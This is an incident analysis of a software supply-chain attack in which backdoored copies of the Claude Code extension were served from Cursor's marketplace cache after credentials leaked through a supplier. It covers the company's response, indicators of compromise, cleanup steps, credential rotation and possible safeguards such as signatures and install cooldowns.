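Cursor wrote in its first notice that it removed the malicious version "immediately upon detection". If so, nearly all of the eleven hours passed before anyone at Cursor knew about the extension. Cursor's monitoring had detected the intruder elsewhere but was slow to detect a changed file in the cache.

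Outside researchers also noticed the extension. In a post, OpenSourceMalware thanked Dean Hardcastle for alerting it when "he saw this happen in real time". This could mean he saw the malicious version while Cursor was still serving it, but the post doesn't give the time he saw it. OpenSourceMalware published the post at 2:42 a.m. Pacific Time on October 30, about 13 hours after Cursor had removed the extension.

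Phorion also says it "discovered" the compromise. The company sells software that watches Macs for signs of an attack, so it may have seen the malicious code run on a customer's computer. But when Hall published Phorion's analysis on October 30, he reported that Cursor had already removed the release, and he didn't say when Phorion first noticed the compromise.

We therefore can't tell who was first, or whether one of these researchers alerted Cursor. Cursor named no outside source in its notice. Knowing would help us judge how well Cursor could protect its marketplace, because if an outsider's message prompted the removal, the extension might otherwise have stayed up longer.

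### Removing the extension and closing the marketplace

Removing the malicious files stopped new downloads of them. Cursor then closed the whole extension marketplace, because someone who could replace one extension might have replaced others.

Closing the marketplace may have protected users from more than Cursor realised at the time. Cursor's first notice named only 2.1.313 and said there was no evidence that other versions were affected. But the Windows hash in that notice belonged to 2.1.312, so Cursor evidently already had a copy of that package and had listed it under the wrong version. Even if staff removed only 2.1.313, the closure would have kept 2.1.312 from reaching anyone else. Cursor now gives 1:35 p.m. as the end of the exposure for both versions.

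While the marketplace was closed, Cursor's users couldn't get any extension from it, including a clean copy of Claude Code. The Hacker News called the closure brief. Cursor had reported the marketplace back online before it revised its notice on October 30, so the closure lasted less than 22 hours.

Cursor also asked the cloud provider hosting the attacker's server to take it offline. The shutdown closed every tunnel and stopped the beacons, which protected affected computers without their owners having to do anything. It did not remove the attacker's key or startup scripts from those computers, and the attacker kept whatever the beacons had already sent.

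Before reopening the marketplace, Cursor checked its other extensions and rebuilt the store that holds them. It has not said how it checked them, but it could have compared the hash of each stored package with that of the same package on Open VSX, where the attacker had changed nothing. A rebuild can also remove changes to the store itself, such as an extra account that the attacker could use to get back in.

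### Replacing credentials and servers

To rotate a credential, a company issues a new one, switches its programs to it and cancels the old one. Any program that staff forget to switch will stop working, so companies seldom rotate everything at once.

Cursor said in its first notice that it had rotated its keys, but did not say which ones. In November it said it had replaced every exposed credential it found, and then all the others in use across its internal systems. Replacing them all was more work, but it shut out any attacker who had taken a credential the investigators did not know about.

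Cursor then redeployed all its production services, replacing the running copies with fresh ones. This removes anything an intruder has hidden on a running server, as long as the code for the fresh copies is clean. If Cursor is right that the attacker never reached its production systems, there was nothing to remove, and the redeployment was a precaution in case the investigation had missed something.

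Cursor made two other changes to guard against future attacks. It restricted the network locations from which its service providers' credentials work, "where possible", so a thief elsewhere can't use them. It also began scanning all its code repositories for secrets and extended the scanning to other internal data. Cursor doesn't say whether that data includes coding agent traces, where the attacker found the first credentials.

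### Leaving Fireworks

Cursor stopped using Fireworks to run models for its users and cut off the supplier's access to every shared dataset. Cursor said the attacker had not seen live requests, so moving this traffic was a precaution that kept new requests from any intruder still inside Fireworks.

Cursor gives no date for the move. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the morning after it first heard from the company and deleted its data there a day later. Neither company could recover what the attacker had already copied.

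According to 杨, Fireworks replaced affected credentials, isolated the infected systems and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also temporarily switched off some services, including the one that let customers upload and download training datasets themselves.

### Outside investigators and the last attacker activity

Cursor hired outside forensics experts, who look for traces of an intruder in logs and on computers, to support its investigation. Outside experts are less likely than a company's own staff to overlook the staff's mistakes. Still, Cursor pays them, and its account doesn't name them or include a report from them. Fireworks, by contrast, named Unit 42 as its investigator, Greig reported.

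The last attacker activity that Cursor has seen was on November 1, three days after the malicious release. By then it was public knowledge that Cursor had found the release. Cursor blocked the activity but doesn't say what the attacker tried. The attacker may have used a stolen credential that no longer worked, which would suggest that the rotation had succeeded. Or they may still have had some access that day, which Cursor then cut off.

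Cursor says it believes the incident is contained. It can judge this well for its own systems, but it would not normally see a thief using a customer's stolen key at another company.

### The first notice and its revision

Users learned about the attack in stages:

| When | What Cursor told users for the first time |
|---|---|
| October 29–30, first notice | The malicious 2.1.313, when it was available, what it did, and how to check and clean a computer |
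| October 30, 11:30 a.m., revised notice | The malicious 2.1.312, and separate hashes for all four altered packages |
| From October 30, direct messages | Whether the recipient was affected and, for some, which keys to replace |
| November 13, fuller account | The key exposed by Fireworks, the stolen traces, the attacker's access to internal data, and how the malicious copies got into the cache |

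Cursor published its first notice in less than a day. It included the hours of the exposure, a one-line check and cleanup scripts for macOS and Windows, and a long list of indicators of compromise, which are files, addresses, keys and hashes whose presence suggests that a computer was attacked.

But only one of the two hashes that the first notice gave for the altered packages matches any of the four packages Cursor now lists, so a company that searched for those hashes alone would have missed the other three packages. Cursor dropped the unmatched hash, for macOS, without explanation. It may have been a copying error, or someone may have unpacked and repacked the extension before computing the hash, which can change the result even if the code inside stays the same.

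A search for the server's address or the label svc-telemetry would have worked better, since these apply to both versions and were in the notice from the start. However, the notice told only people with 2.1.313 to run the check, so someone with 2.1.312 could have read it on October 29, looked up their version and concluded that they were safe.

Cursor corrected the same page and kept its original date. The title now named both versions, but the only record of the change was a short note at the bottom saying that Cursor had updated the indicators and clarified the affected versions. A reader who had already been reassured had little reason to come back. Cursor could have put the new version number in a dated correction at the top. The revision also removed the number of affected users.

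### Messages to affected customers

Cursor says it began contacting affected users and team administrators on October 30, by email and through notices in the editor. If a team's credentials were exposed, its administrator received a list of the keys to replace. This is much more useful than general advice to change all passwords. Tom, who runs the online shop, would probably not remember that an agent read his payment key in 2025, so a message naming the key would save him a long search.

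Cursor also asked the services that had issued the exposed keys to cancel them. Even if Tom missed the email, his payment company could cancel the stolen key. That would stop his shop from taking payments until he installed a new one, but this is usually better than leaving a thief with access. Cursor has not said how many services agreed.

By November 13, Cursor said it had contacted everyone affected. It has not said when it sent the last message, or whether people whose data was in the traces heard as early as those who might have received the extension.

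### What the first notice left out

Neither version of the notice mentioned the stolen traces or the attacker's access to Cursor's internal data. In November, Cursor wrote that it had disclosed the malicious extension and also "shared that we were investigating a security incident", but the notice had presented the extension as the incident. Someone who had never installed Claude Code would have concluded that the matter did not concern them.

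If the numbered list is in chronological order, Cursor knew about the wider intrusion when it wrote the notice. It had good reasons not to describe the intrusion in full, since the attacker was still active and Cursor may not yet have known whose data they had taken. But one sentence about unauthorised access to internal tools would have told the attacker almost nothing new and would have let customers replace any keys they had sent to the support team. Two weeks was a long time to keep quiet about the intrusion itself, even if it was a reasonable time for a full explanation.

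The November account addressed anoni.net's criticism that nobody had explained how a malicious package could appear under Anthropic's name. Cursor has not publicly answered Hall's warning about Macs that already had Remote Login on.

Cursor divided responsibility fairly in its November account. Before listing the events, it acknowledged that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operated", and it apologised at the end, though the list opens with "It started at Fireworks", which could look like an attempt to blame a supplier. Fireworks exposed the key, but Cursor had left working credentials in the files that the key opened, and the attacker used one of Cursor's own credentials to change the cache.

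## Checking and cleaning an affected computer

Cursor could repair its own systems, but the attacker's key and startup scripts were on users' computers, where only the users or their employers could remove them.

### Who needs to check

Cursor asks people to check if they installed or updated to version 2.1.312 or 2.1.313 from its extension marketplace, on macOS or Windows, while the malicious copies were available on October 29. People who use only VS Code, or run Claude Code only in a terminal, don't need to check.

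Few people know when their editor last updated an extension, and a newer version has probably replaced the October one. Anyone who had the Claude Code extension in Cursor that day can save time by running the check.

A company with many developers has a harder job. Focused Hunts points out that companies that already collect the names of extension folders can find out in minutes who had version 2.1.313, while others have to ask each developer.

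### Cursor's test and what it can miss

Cursor's test searches the user's list of trusted SSH keys for svc-telemetry, the label on the attacker's key. On a Mac, this part of the command does the work:

`grep -qs svc-telemetry ~/.ssh/authorized_keys`

Grep is a standard program that searches files for text. The rest of the command prints "svc-telemetry key found" if there is a match and "No key found; machine not impacted" if there isn't.

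A match is strong evidence that the malicious code ran, because hardly anyone would give their own key that label. The other message is less reliable. Suppose Ana's editor downloaded the malicious 2.1.313 on October 29, but she didn't restart it until the next morning. A test on the evening of October 29 would have found no key, because the attacker's code had not run yet. The code could have added the key after the restart.

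The test can also search the wrong place. The `~` stands for the home folder of whoever runs the command, so a technician who logs in to Ana's laptop with their own account will search their own list. And the `s` in `-qs` hides error messages, so if grep can't open the file, the user sees only "No key found".

Finally, the test would miss the key if an attacker who had logged in had changed the label, which is why Hall recommends checking the fingerprint too. This command lists the fingerprint of every key in the file:

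`ssh-keygen -lf ~/.ssh/authorized_keys`

Cursor and OpenSourceMalware give the same fingerprint for the attacker's key:

`SHA256:0Z6R+DF64Do2nwQic8a7kkfDLNNk4IiK+2U2Rci4htk`

Even this finds only the key that the malicious code added. An attacker who logged in could have added another, so it is worth checking that every key in the list belongs there. On most laptops the list is short or doesn't exist.

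### Other signs of the attack

The malicious code left traces in several places, and each is evidence of something slightly different. Most of these indicators come from Cursor's notice:

| Where to look | What to look for | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's extension folders | An extension.js file that contains both svc-telemetry and 134.209.82.225 | The computer has a malicious copy, which may not have run |
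| The .config folder in the user's home folder | .smt and .smtk on macOS, smt.cmd and smtk on Windows | The code ran and prepared the tunnel to restart |
| Programs that start automatically | com.apple.sysmond in the user's own LaunchAgents folder, a scheduled task called SysMon, or sysmon.cmd in the Startup folder | The same |
| The temporary folder | A file whose name starts with .stk_ | The code unpacked the tunnel key |
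| Running programs | An SSH command that contains `*:0:localhost:22` | The computer is trying to open the tunnel, or has opened it |
| Network records | Connections to 134.209.82.225 on port 22 or 8099 | The computer contacted the attacker's server, or tried to |
| SSH login records | A login with the attacker's key | The attacker got in |

On a Mac, this command searches the first of these places:

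`grep -rl svc-telemetry ~/.cursor/extensions`

It can find a malicious copy that the editor has not loaded yet, which Cursor's test would miss. If the user has since updated the extension, the editor may have deleted the old folder, so finding nothing does not rule out an attack.

Cursor also gives hashes for the four altered packages. These are of limited use on a developer's computer, because the editor unpacks a package and may not keep the original file. They are more useful to a company that stores copies of the packages it distributes.

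Some traces are too common to indicate an attack on their own. Cursor warns that a visit to either of the websites the code used to look up the computer's public address is not a sign of attack. Developers also routinely make outgoing SSH connections, so a company should search its records for the attacker's address rather than for port 22. Traffic on port 8099 is more unusual. Focused Hunts suggests looking in web proxy logs for messages sent to an address ending in /beacon, and in the Windows security log for event 4698, which records the creation of a scheduled task.

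Network records are usually on another machine, where an attacker who logged in to the laptop could not easily delete them. They may also be the only evidence left if somebody has already cleaned the laptop.

### The order of cleanup

Uninstalling or updating the extension changes only the extension's own folder, so the login key, the scripts and the startup entries need a separate cleanup.

Cursor's first notice tells users to isolate an affected computer, remove the backdoor, consider rebuilding the machine and then replace credentials. It has no step for preserving evidence, which should come before the removal:

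1. **Isolate the computer.** Turn off Wi-Fi and unplug any network cable. This ends any login in progress, which deleting the key would not do. Leave the computer on, because shutting it down ends the running programs that an investigator may want to see.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the malicious extension, the scripts, the startup entries and the list of trusted keys to an external drive, along with a list of running programs and the SSH login records. The removal will delete much of this.
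3. **Stop the tunnel.** Close Cursor first. On a Mac, then turn off the com.apple.sysmond LaunchAgent before ending the script and the SSH program. In the opposite order, macOS would restart the script, and the script would restart the tunnel.
4. **Remove the extension, the startup entries, the scripts and the attacker's key.** If the malicious extension is still there when Cursor next opens, it can put everything else back.
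5. **Decide whether to rebuild the computer,** which means erasing the disk and reinstalling the operating system.
6. **Replace credentials from a trusted computer.** If Ana created a new cloud key on a laptop that the attacker could still reach, the attacker could take the new key too.

Anyone with a second computer should start cancelling important credentials as soon as the affected one is offline, without waiting for steps 2 to 5. A thief can keep using a stolen key without access to the computer it came from. The new credentials must stay off the affected computer until it is clean.

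Hall advises organisations to call in incident responders if they find that someone used version 2.1.313. That is sensible for a bank, but a student with one laptop will probably have to rely on the steps above.

### What Cursor's scripts remove

Cursor provides cleanup scripts for macOS and Windows. They carry out steps 3 and 4 by removing the malicious extension, the startup entries and their scripts, the running tunnel programs and the attacker's key. A user who has disconnected the affected computer can download the script on another one and copy it over on a USB stick.

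The macOS script has to run as the affected user, not as root, the Mac's most privileged account. Root has its own home folder, so a script run as root could look there and miss the user's files. The Windows script needs administrator rights, probably because an ordinary user can't delete a task that runs under the SYSTEM account.

If anything remains, the scripts end with a non-zero exit status, which is how programs usually report failure. The status isn't shown on screen, but on a Mac the user can see it by typing `echo $?` immediately after the script ends. A 0 means the script found nothing left to remove.

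The scripts look for the parts of this backdoor, so they may miss anything else an attacker installed after logging in. Cursor doesn't say that the scripts switch off the SSH service, so it's worth checking whether Remote Login is on and turning it off by hand if it isn't needed.

### When to rebuild

Whether to rebuild depends mainly on whether the attacker could have logged in. If Ana's Mac had Remote Login off the whole time, removing the known parts is probably enough. If it was on, she should rebuild unless she has good evidence that nobody used the key, because she can't list everything a person with access to her account might have changed.

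The SSH login records could provide that evidence, but macOS may have deleted the October entries by December, which would make an empty log inconclusive. Rebuilding the computer is safer in that case, particularly if it can reach a company's systems.

If Ana restores her whole home folder from a backup made on October 30, she may also restore the attacker's key and the startup script. She could instead use a backup from before October 29, or copy back only her documents and projects and then search them for the indicators. Some developers synchronise their list of trusted keys between computers, which would have spread the attacker's key to machines that never had the extension.

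### Why cleanup still matters with the server offline

Taking the attacker's server offline left the key and the startup scripts in place. The key still works from any device that can reach the computer's SSH service, such as another device on the same office network. The scripts keep connecting to the server's old address without verifying the server that responds.

Nobody has reported the address being reused, so the following scenarios are inferred from the code. Cloud providers commonly give old addresses to new customers. Most new customers would run an ordinary server that rejects the tunnel key, and they might notice only failed logins. But someone who obtained the address on purpose could set up a server that accepts the key, and the tunnels would open again.

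If that person were the original attacker, they could log in to any of these computers that have SSH turned on. A stranger would not have the private login key, so they would need the user's password or another way in. This is unlikely to happen to any particular user, but removing the scripts takes a few minutes and rules it out.

### Which credentials to replace first

Cursor advises replacing every credential accessible from an affected computer, including sessions, which are stored sign-ins such as the one that keeps a browser logged in to a website. There can be dozens of credentials to replace, so the order matters.

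Suppose Ana finds the attacker's key on her Mac, and Remote Login was on. She works on a bank's payment system and has these credentials:

| Order | Credential | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amazon cloud key with administrator rights | Copy customer data, delete servers and create more keys |
| 2 | GitHub token that can change the payment system's code | Copy the code or add something malicious to it |
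| 3 | Anthropic API key | Use or resell access to the models at the bank's expense |
| 4 | Password for a test database of invented customers | Very little |

Ana should cancel the cloud key first because a thief could do serious damage with it in minutes. The GitHub token comes next because a colleague at her bank has to approve each change before it reaches customers, and might catch malicious code in time.

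If the cloud key could only read a folder of test images and the bank released every code change automatically, the GitHub token would be more dangerous and the order would be different. The order depends on what each credential can do, and the name of the service is a poor guide to that.

Cancelling the cloud key may not be enough either, because any other key the thief has created with it will still work. Ana, or whoever manages the bank's cloud account, should look for users and keys that nobody recognises and check the records for what the old key did after October 29. She should also look for new SSH keys and tokens on GitHub.

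If Remote Login had been off, the attacker would have had only the details in the beacon. Ana would still be wise to replace the credentials in the same order, but she could do it over a day or two instead of immediately.

Ana's list should include whatever she has stored in Cursor itself. The security company LayerX found that any installed extension could read the API keys and session tokens that Cursor kept on the computer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026). LayerX rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity. Cursor reportedly replied that users were responsible for deciding what to trust, and the flaw had not been fixed as of April 28. The published analyses of the October malware don't describe it reading these keys and tokens, but someone who logged in as Ana could have read them.

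### People who need new keys but no cleanup

Tom, whose payment key was in an exposed trace from 2025, may never have installed the Claude Code extension. If he runs Cursor's test, it will correctly report that his computer has no svc-telemetry key, but it can't show that the attacker copied his payment key from Cursor's storage. The test has the same limitation for people who sent a key to Cursor's support team.

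People whose keys were exposed only through Cursor's data need to replace those keys, but they can do it from their usual computer and don't have to isolate or rebuild anything. Cursor sent each affected team's administrators a list of the team's exposed keys, so developers may have to ask an administrator whether their keys are on it. Someone whose computer was also affected should replace the listed keys and clean the computer, since the list covers only what was in Cursor's data and not the other credentials on the computer.

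## Safeguards that bear on each step

A safeguard at any step between the theft of Fireworks's key and the installation of the altered package could have kept the malicious extension from users, but only a safeguard at the earliest step would also have protected the traces.

### Supplier keys with limits on place and time

David recommends that companies limit what each key they give a supplier can open and which networks it works from. If all of Fireworks's training machines had internet addresses beginning with 203.0.113, Cursor could have set its storage service to accept the key only from those addresses. A thief who copied the key to a computer outside that range would then have been unable to use it there.

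In October, restricting the key to approved addresses would have made it useless to the attacker if it was stolen in the first Fireworks breach and used elsewhere. The restriction might not have worked in the second breach, when, as Greig reported, the intruder ran a program on Fireworks's own development machines. Requests from those machines could have come from an approved address.

The limit also needs upkeep, because jobs fail if the customer doesn't update the list of addresses whenever a supplier moves work to new machines. A customer could avoid this by approving all the addresses of a large cloud provider, but a thief could then get around the limit by renting a server there.

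An expiry date on a key helps most when the supplier needs the data for a single project. If Cursor's key had expired when a project ended in the spring, it would have been useless by October. Expiry helps less against a thief who works quickly. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief can copy 360 gigabytes in an hour, so even a one-hour key may be enough to copy everything in a small bucket. A supplier that needs the data every day also needs a way to get new keys, and an intruder on its machines may be able to get them the same way.

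### Traces without secrets

Redaction software can replace each secret in a trace with a placeholder. If Cursor's redaction software had caught every secret, the attacker would have had some users' code and prompts but no credentials to continue the attack with.

Redacting a trace before storing it is safer than waiting until it is shared, because no full copy remains for an intruder to find. But the redaction is permanent, and the software sometimes removes harmless text, such as the long, random-looking strings that identify versions of files. These strings are common in software projects, and a model may learn less from traces without them.

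Redaction can also fail because some of the data bypasses it. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes a flaw of this kind that has no known connection to Cursor. It was in LangSmith, which developers use to record what their AI programs do. LangSmith had a setting for hiding a model's output. Many programs display an answer piece by piece as the model produces it, and LangSmith recorded each piece as a separate event. The setting did not apply to those events, so text that should have been hidden was still recorded.

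Better redaction rules protect old traces only if the company applies them to those traces. Deleting the traces would have been simpler, but Cursor would have lost training material. Most of the traces were from 2025, so if Cursor had kept traces for only six months, the attacker would have found few of them in October 2026.

### Credentials that expire on their own

Secrets in a trace are less useful to an attacker if they have expired. Many companies give their staff and programs credentials that last only hours. An employee signs in with a password and a second proof of identity, and receives a token that expires at the end of the day. A program proves its identity to the cloud platform it runs on and gets a new token every hour.

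If Cursor's tools had accepted only short-lived tokens, an attacker with traces from 2025 would have found almost nothing usable. The credential for the marketplace cache would probably have expired too, unless Cursor had issued it shortly before the attacker found it. Because the stolen data was old, this might have been the most effective safeguard.

Cursor couldn't have used short-lived tokens everywhere. Some services offer only keys that last until someone cancels them, and Cursor doesn't control how long its customers' keys last. A long outage in the system that issues the tokens would also lock out every program that depends on it. And a program often holds a longer-lived credential for requesting new tokens, so a thief who finds that credential can keep getting new ones.

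### Separate write access to the cache

Only the program that copies packages from Open VSX regularly needs to write to the marketplace cache. Cursor could have given write access to that program alone and tied the permission to the machine it runs on, so that there was no key to leave in old source code or an email. The credential the attacker found might then have let them read extensions but not replace them.

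Cursor has not said whose credential it was. It may have belonged to the copying program, in which case Cursor had separated the access but left the credential where the attacker could find it.

Storage services can also refuse to overwrite existing files. This suits a cache of extensions, because a published version should never change. With this protection on, the attacker could not have replaced version 2.1.313 once the genuine copy was in place, but they could still have added an invented version with a higher number.

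These limits make emergencies harder to handle. Staff who have to remove a malicious package at night need an account with wider rights, which the company has to protect especially well. An alarm that goes off when anything other than the copying program changes a file is less of a burden. It would not have prevented the attack, but it might have ended it in much less than eleven hours.

Cursor runs automated malware analysis on extensions before offering them for download, according to its *Extensions* help page as of August 2026. The attacker put the altered copies directly in the cache, probably past the point where this analysis runs.

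### Verifying a package before installation

The last chance to stop the altered package was on the user's computer, before the editor unpacked it. The editor could have compared the package's hash with the hash of Anthropic's original, as long as it got the original's hash from somewhere the attacker could not change.

If Cursor had stored the expected hash in the cache next to the package, an attacker who could replace the package could presumably have replaced the hash too. The altered package would then have matched the new hash, and the editor would have installed the malware.

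| Where the expected value comes from | What the editor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A hash in the altered cache | 7be2, which the attacker put there | The editor installs the package |
| A hash fetched directly from Open VSX | a41c | The editor rejects the package |
| A signature in the altered cache, checked with a trusted public key | The signature fits only the package with hash a41c | The editor rejects the package |

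Fetching the hash from Open VSX would have worked, but then nobody could have installed an extension while the registry was down.

A signature avoids this problem. The signer signs the package's hash with a private key, and the editor checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature can safely be stored in the same cache as the package, because an attacker who changes the package can't make a new signature without the private key, and the old signature won't match the changed package.

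The editor has to get the public key from a safer source than the cache. If it downloaded the key from the altered cache too, the attacker could sign the malware with their own key and supply the matching public key.

#### What a signature proves and who signs

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. It doesn't prove that the code is harmless, and it identifies the author only if the author signed the file.

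The registry normally signs VS Code extensions. Microsoft's marketplace signs each package published there, which Microsoft calls repository signing, and VS Code checks the signature when it installs the package. Microsoft's signing software is proprietary, so makers of other editors need a substitute. Pkg Stats' *node-ovsx-sign* page describes an open-source one that uses different cryptographic formats but works with VS Code's existing signature-checking process.

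Open VSX also signs packages in its own name, so its signature shows that Open VSX published a file, but not that Anthropic wrote it. Checking that signature would have been enough to detect the altered files on October 29, because Open VSX had never published them.

Cursor also gives some publishers a verification badge, but the badge does not replace a signature. In *Extension publisher verified on OpenVSX not showing as such in Cursor*, JBL_Sonar asked why a publisher's verified status had not carried over from the registry, and Cursor's staff replied that the company does its own verification. Both checks concern the publisher's identity, so a badge next to Anthropic's name would have looked the same whichever file was in the cache.

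#### Whether Cursor checked signatures

We can't establish whether Cursor's editor checked signatures by default in October 2026, though it certainly could check them. In February, acamp reported in *Extensions Fail to Install in Dev Containers* (2026) that failed signature checks were blocking extensions in version 2.5 and that going back to version 2.4 solved the problem. Someone who appears to work for Cursor replied that signature verification was new and that they had thought it was still switched off.

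By August, Cursor's help page described signature verification as optional. Companies on the enterprise plan could require a valid Open VSX signature for every installation. This suggests that most users had no such requirement, but Cursor may have changed the default before October 29. Neither of Cursor's statements about the attack mentions signatures.

The best evidence would be whether anyone at a company that required signatures received a malicious copy. Cursor has not said.

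#### What verification costs

Signature checks sometimes block genuine software. In the case acamp reported, the part of Cursor that runs inside containers (isolated development environments) lacked a component for checking signatures. When the check failed for Microsoft's Python extension, Cursor also removed related extensions it had already installed, leaving the user with no working Python tools.

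The same month, Steve_Han's *Ms-toolsai.jupyter extension fails to install via CLI/UI* traced another failure to a corrupt signature file. The extension was intact, but Cursor's marketplace had supplied 64 characters of plain text instead of a signature archive, so the editor would not install it. Cursor fixed both problems.

Other products have had similar trouble. An early build of a Red Hat development product would not install popular extensions because the marketplace had not signed them, according to Red Hat's *Cannot install any extension from popular list in VS Code Editor*. When a signing key belonging to the software company Coder expired, downloads failed for everyone using the affected versions of its VS Code extension. Coder fixed this in January 2026 and suggested that people who couldn't update immediately turn verification off.

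That is a reasonable way to get people working again, but some of them will forget to switch it back on.

#### How verification fails

acamp suggested that Cursor could install an extension without verification when verification was unavailable. This would have been convenient, and it would also have given an attacker an easy way past the check. Someone who can replace a package in the cache can probably delete or damage its signature too. If the editor then installs the package anyway, the signature protects nobody. A secure editor has to refuse, which means that it will sometimes refuse genuine extensions.

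A registry's signature also depends on the registry's own security. In 2025, Koi found a flaw in how Open VSX published extensions. Koi reported it on May 4, and the fix was in place on June 24, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Vulnerability in Eclipse Open VSX Registry extension publication process*. If an attacker had managed to publish a malicious version through the registry, an editor would have had no reason to reject the registry's signature on it.

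The Eclipse Foundation then looked for versions that someone might have published improperly. According to its *Eclipse Open VSX Registry Security Advisory*, staff reviewed suspicious versions by hand, partly by comparing them with Microsoft's marketplace and with the release dates in each project's repository, and found no sign of tampering. Comparing two separately run registries can reveal a problem that a signature can't, because an attacker would have to alter both to hide it.

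Anthropic could also sign its own extension before uploading it. An editor with Anthropic's public key could then reject a package that the registry had altered. But every editor would need a reliable way to match keys to publishers, and every publisher would have to protect a private key, which is a large burden for someone who maintains a free colour theme.

### A delay before automatic updates

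An editor can also delay installing a new version, so that other people have time to find out whether it is malicious. Cursor offers this as an install cooldown. An administrator can set the number of hours for a whole team, and individual users can set their own with `extensions.installCooldownHours`. The default in August was 0, or no delay.

Heaton argued that an 11-hour wait would have stopped the backdoor. This is true if the wait starts when the altered file appears. But according to Cursor's help page, the wait starts when the version is published, and the attacker reused existing version numbers.

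If Anthropic had published the genuine 2.1.313 at 6 p.m. on October 28, an editor with an 11-hour cooldown could have installed it from 5 a.m. on October 29. By then, the altered copy had been in the cache for two and a half hours. The cooldown would have needed to last nearly 20 hours to outlast the attack. The previous version, 2.1.312, would have passed the cooldown even sooner, and an editor that falls back to the newest version old enough to install might have picked the altered 2.1.312 instead.

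A cooldown of two or three days would probably have kept 2.1.313 away from most users. It would also have delayed the genuine 2.1.314, which replaced the malicious extension on computers that already had it. Cooldowns delay every other security fix in the same way. An attacker who knows about cooldowns can write code that does nothing noticeable for a week.

### Attacks through the registry itself

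Many earlier attacks used extensions uploaded through the registry's normal publishing process, and signature checks would have done little to stop them. A signature from Open VSX on the fake Solidity extension of 2025 would have correctly confirmed that the file was the one its makers had uploaded.

Download counts are no protection either. *Unverified extensions security issue*, a complaint on Cursor's forum, describes a password-stealing program that posed as a popular extension. Open VSX showed 2 million downloads for the fake and 64,000 for the original.

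The useful safeguards here concern who may publish and under what name. According to The Hacker News' *Open VSX Extensions* (2026), the Eclipse Foundation announced in February 2026 that it would check extensions before publication. Until then, it had mostly investigated after someone reported a problem. According to the Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX*, the new checks look for problems including names that imitate another publisher's and secrets published by accident. None of these safeguards could have stopped the October attacker, who bypassed the registry.

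Cursor's own scanning has also let malicious extensions through. In *Flawed extension scanning*, a user reports that Cursor copied their list of VS Code extensions and installed a malicious one from Open VSX. The registry removed the extension after hundreds of installations. The user planned to wipe the disk and change about a thousand passwords.

A company can allow only extensions on an approved list. This keeps out most impostors, but a company whose developers use Claude Code would have had Anthropic's extension on its list, and the altered copy had the same name.

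### Notion and Uber

Like Cursor, Fireworks customers Notion and Uber each traced an incident of their own to the company. They had shared different kinds of data, and the theft did not lead to a malicious product for either of them.

| | Notion | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| What it had shared | Chat transcripts to classify, and requests to AI models | Driver's licence images and the text extracted from them, in storage built for the supplier |
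| What was exposed | Some of the chat transcripts | Names, addresses, dates of birth, licence numbers and images |
| How many | Less than 1% of workspaces | 149,346 people |
| When it heard | November 2 | October 9 |

Notion used Fireworks to sort conversations for a feature called Insights, which tells customers how they use AI. Fireworks first reported the theft of a small dataset, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. On November 6, Fireworks warned that the thieves might also have taken customer data, but Notion had already disconnected from Fireworks and deleted its data there. Notion wrote to affected customers on November 9, switched off Insights and let them look up the exposed conversations in their own workspaces.

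Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. This safeguard takes little effort, and it made the data less useful to a thief, although people often mention their name or employer in conversation.

Uber lost more sensitive data. Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the first count of nearly 7,900 drivers covered only three states and that the total of 149,346 comes from Uber's filing in Oregon. *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor* (Delgado, 2026) reports that Uber had not confirmed Fireworks as the supplier, but *Uber Driver Data Exposed in Fireworks AI Breach* (Abdullahi, 2026) and Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) report that Uber had confirmed it.

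Uber's cloud security team was monitoring the storage but received no alert "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials" (quoted in Delgado). Delgado recommends alerts for unusual behaviour, such as when a supplier's key is used from a new place or to read far more files than normal. Such alerts might have helped Cursor too, since its attacker also had a valid key, but they produce false alarms whenever a supplier starts a large new job.

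Uber cut the connection and replaced the credentials tied to the supplier. It had found no misuse of the drivers' data, according to Bureau of AI, and offered the drivers free credit monitoring.

Uber says the stolen credentials opened none of its other systems. If so, its separate storage worked as intended, but it still lost the licences of nearly 150,000 people. Cursor's storage was also separate from its other systems, but the files in it contained keys to some of them. Cursor could cancel those keys afterwards, whereas Uber's drivers can't change their dates of birth.

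### Fireworks, Cursor and the question of responsibility

Fireworks lost a key that Cursor had trusted it to protect. A customer can't inspect most of a supplier's security, so it has to rely on the supplier's assurances. According to 杨, Fireworks's repairs included withdrawing unnecessary permissions and moving some training jobs to a more isolated environment. Some of its earlier access rules were therefore probably too loose.

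A company that gives keys to suppliers should expect a key to leak eventually. Cursor has acknowledged that its own data, credentials and systems were involved. It chose what to put in the bucket and what conditions to attach to the key. It also controlled the cache and the editor that installed the altered package, and Fireworks had no say in how Cursor protected its marketplace.

Notion, by contrast, wrote that the theft "was not a breach of our systems". That is accurate, since the thieves took Notion's data from Fireworks, but Notion had decided to send the conversations there.

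The contract between Cursor and Fireworks is not public, so outsiders can't tell which of them is legally liable for the losses. In practice, Fireworks was responsible for losing the key, and the two companies share responsibility for the stolen traces. Cursor was mainly responsible for the malicious extension reaching its users, because it could have stopped the attack at several later points without help from Fireworks.

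How much Fireworks and Cursor are each to blame for the copied traces also depends on when Fireworks warned Cursor. If it did so on October 9, when it warned Uber, and Cursor left the key active, any copying after that day was largely Cursor's fault. If Fireworks waited until November, as it did with Notion, Cursor had to discover the theft by itself.
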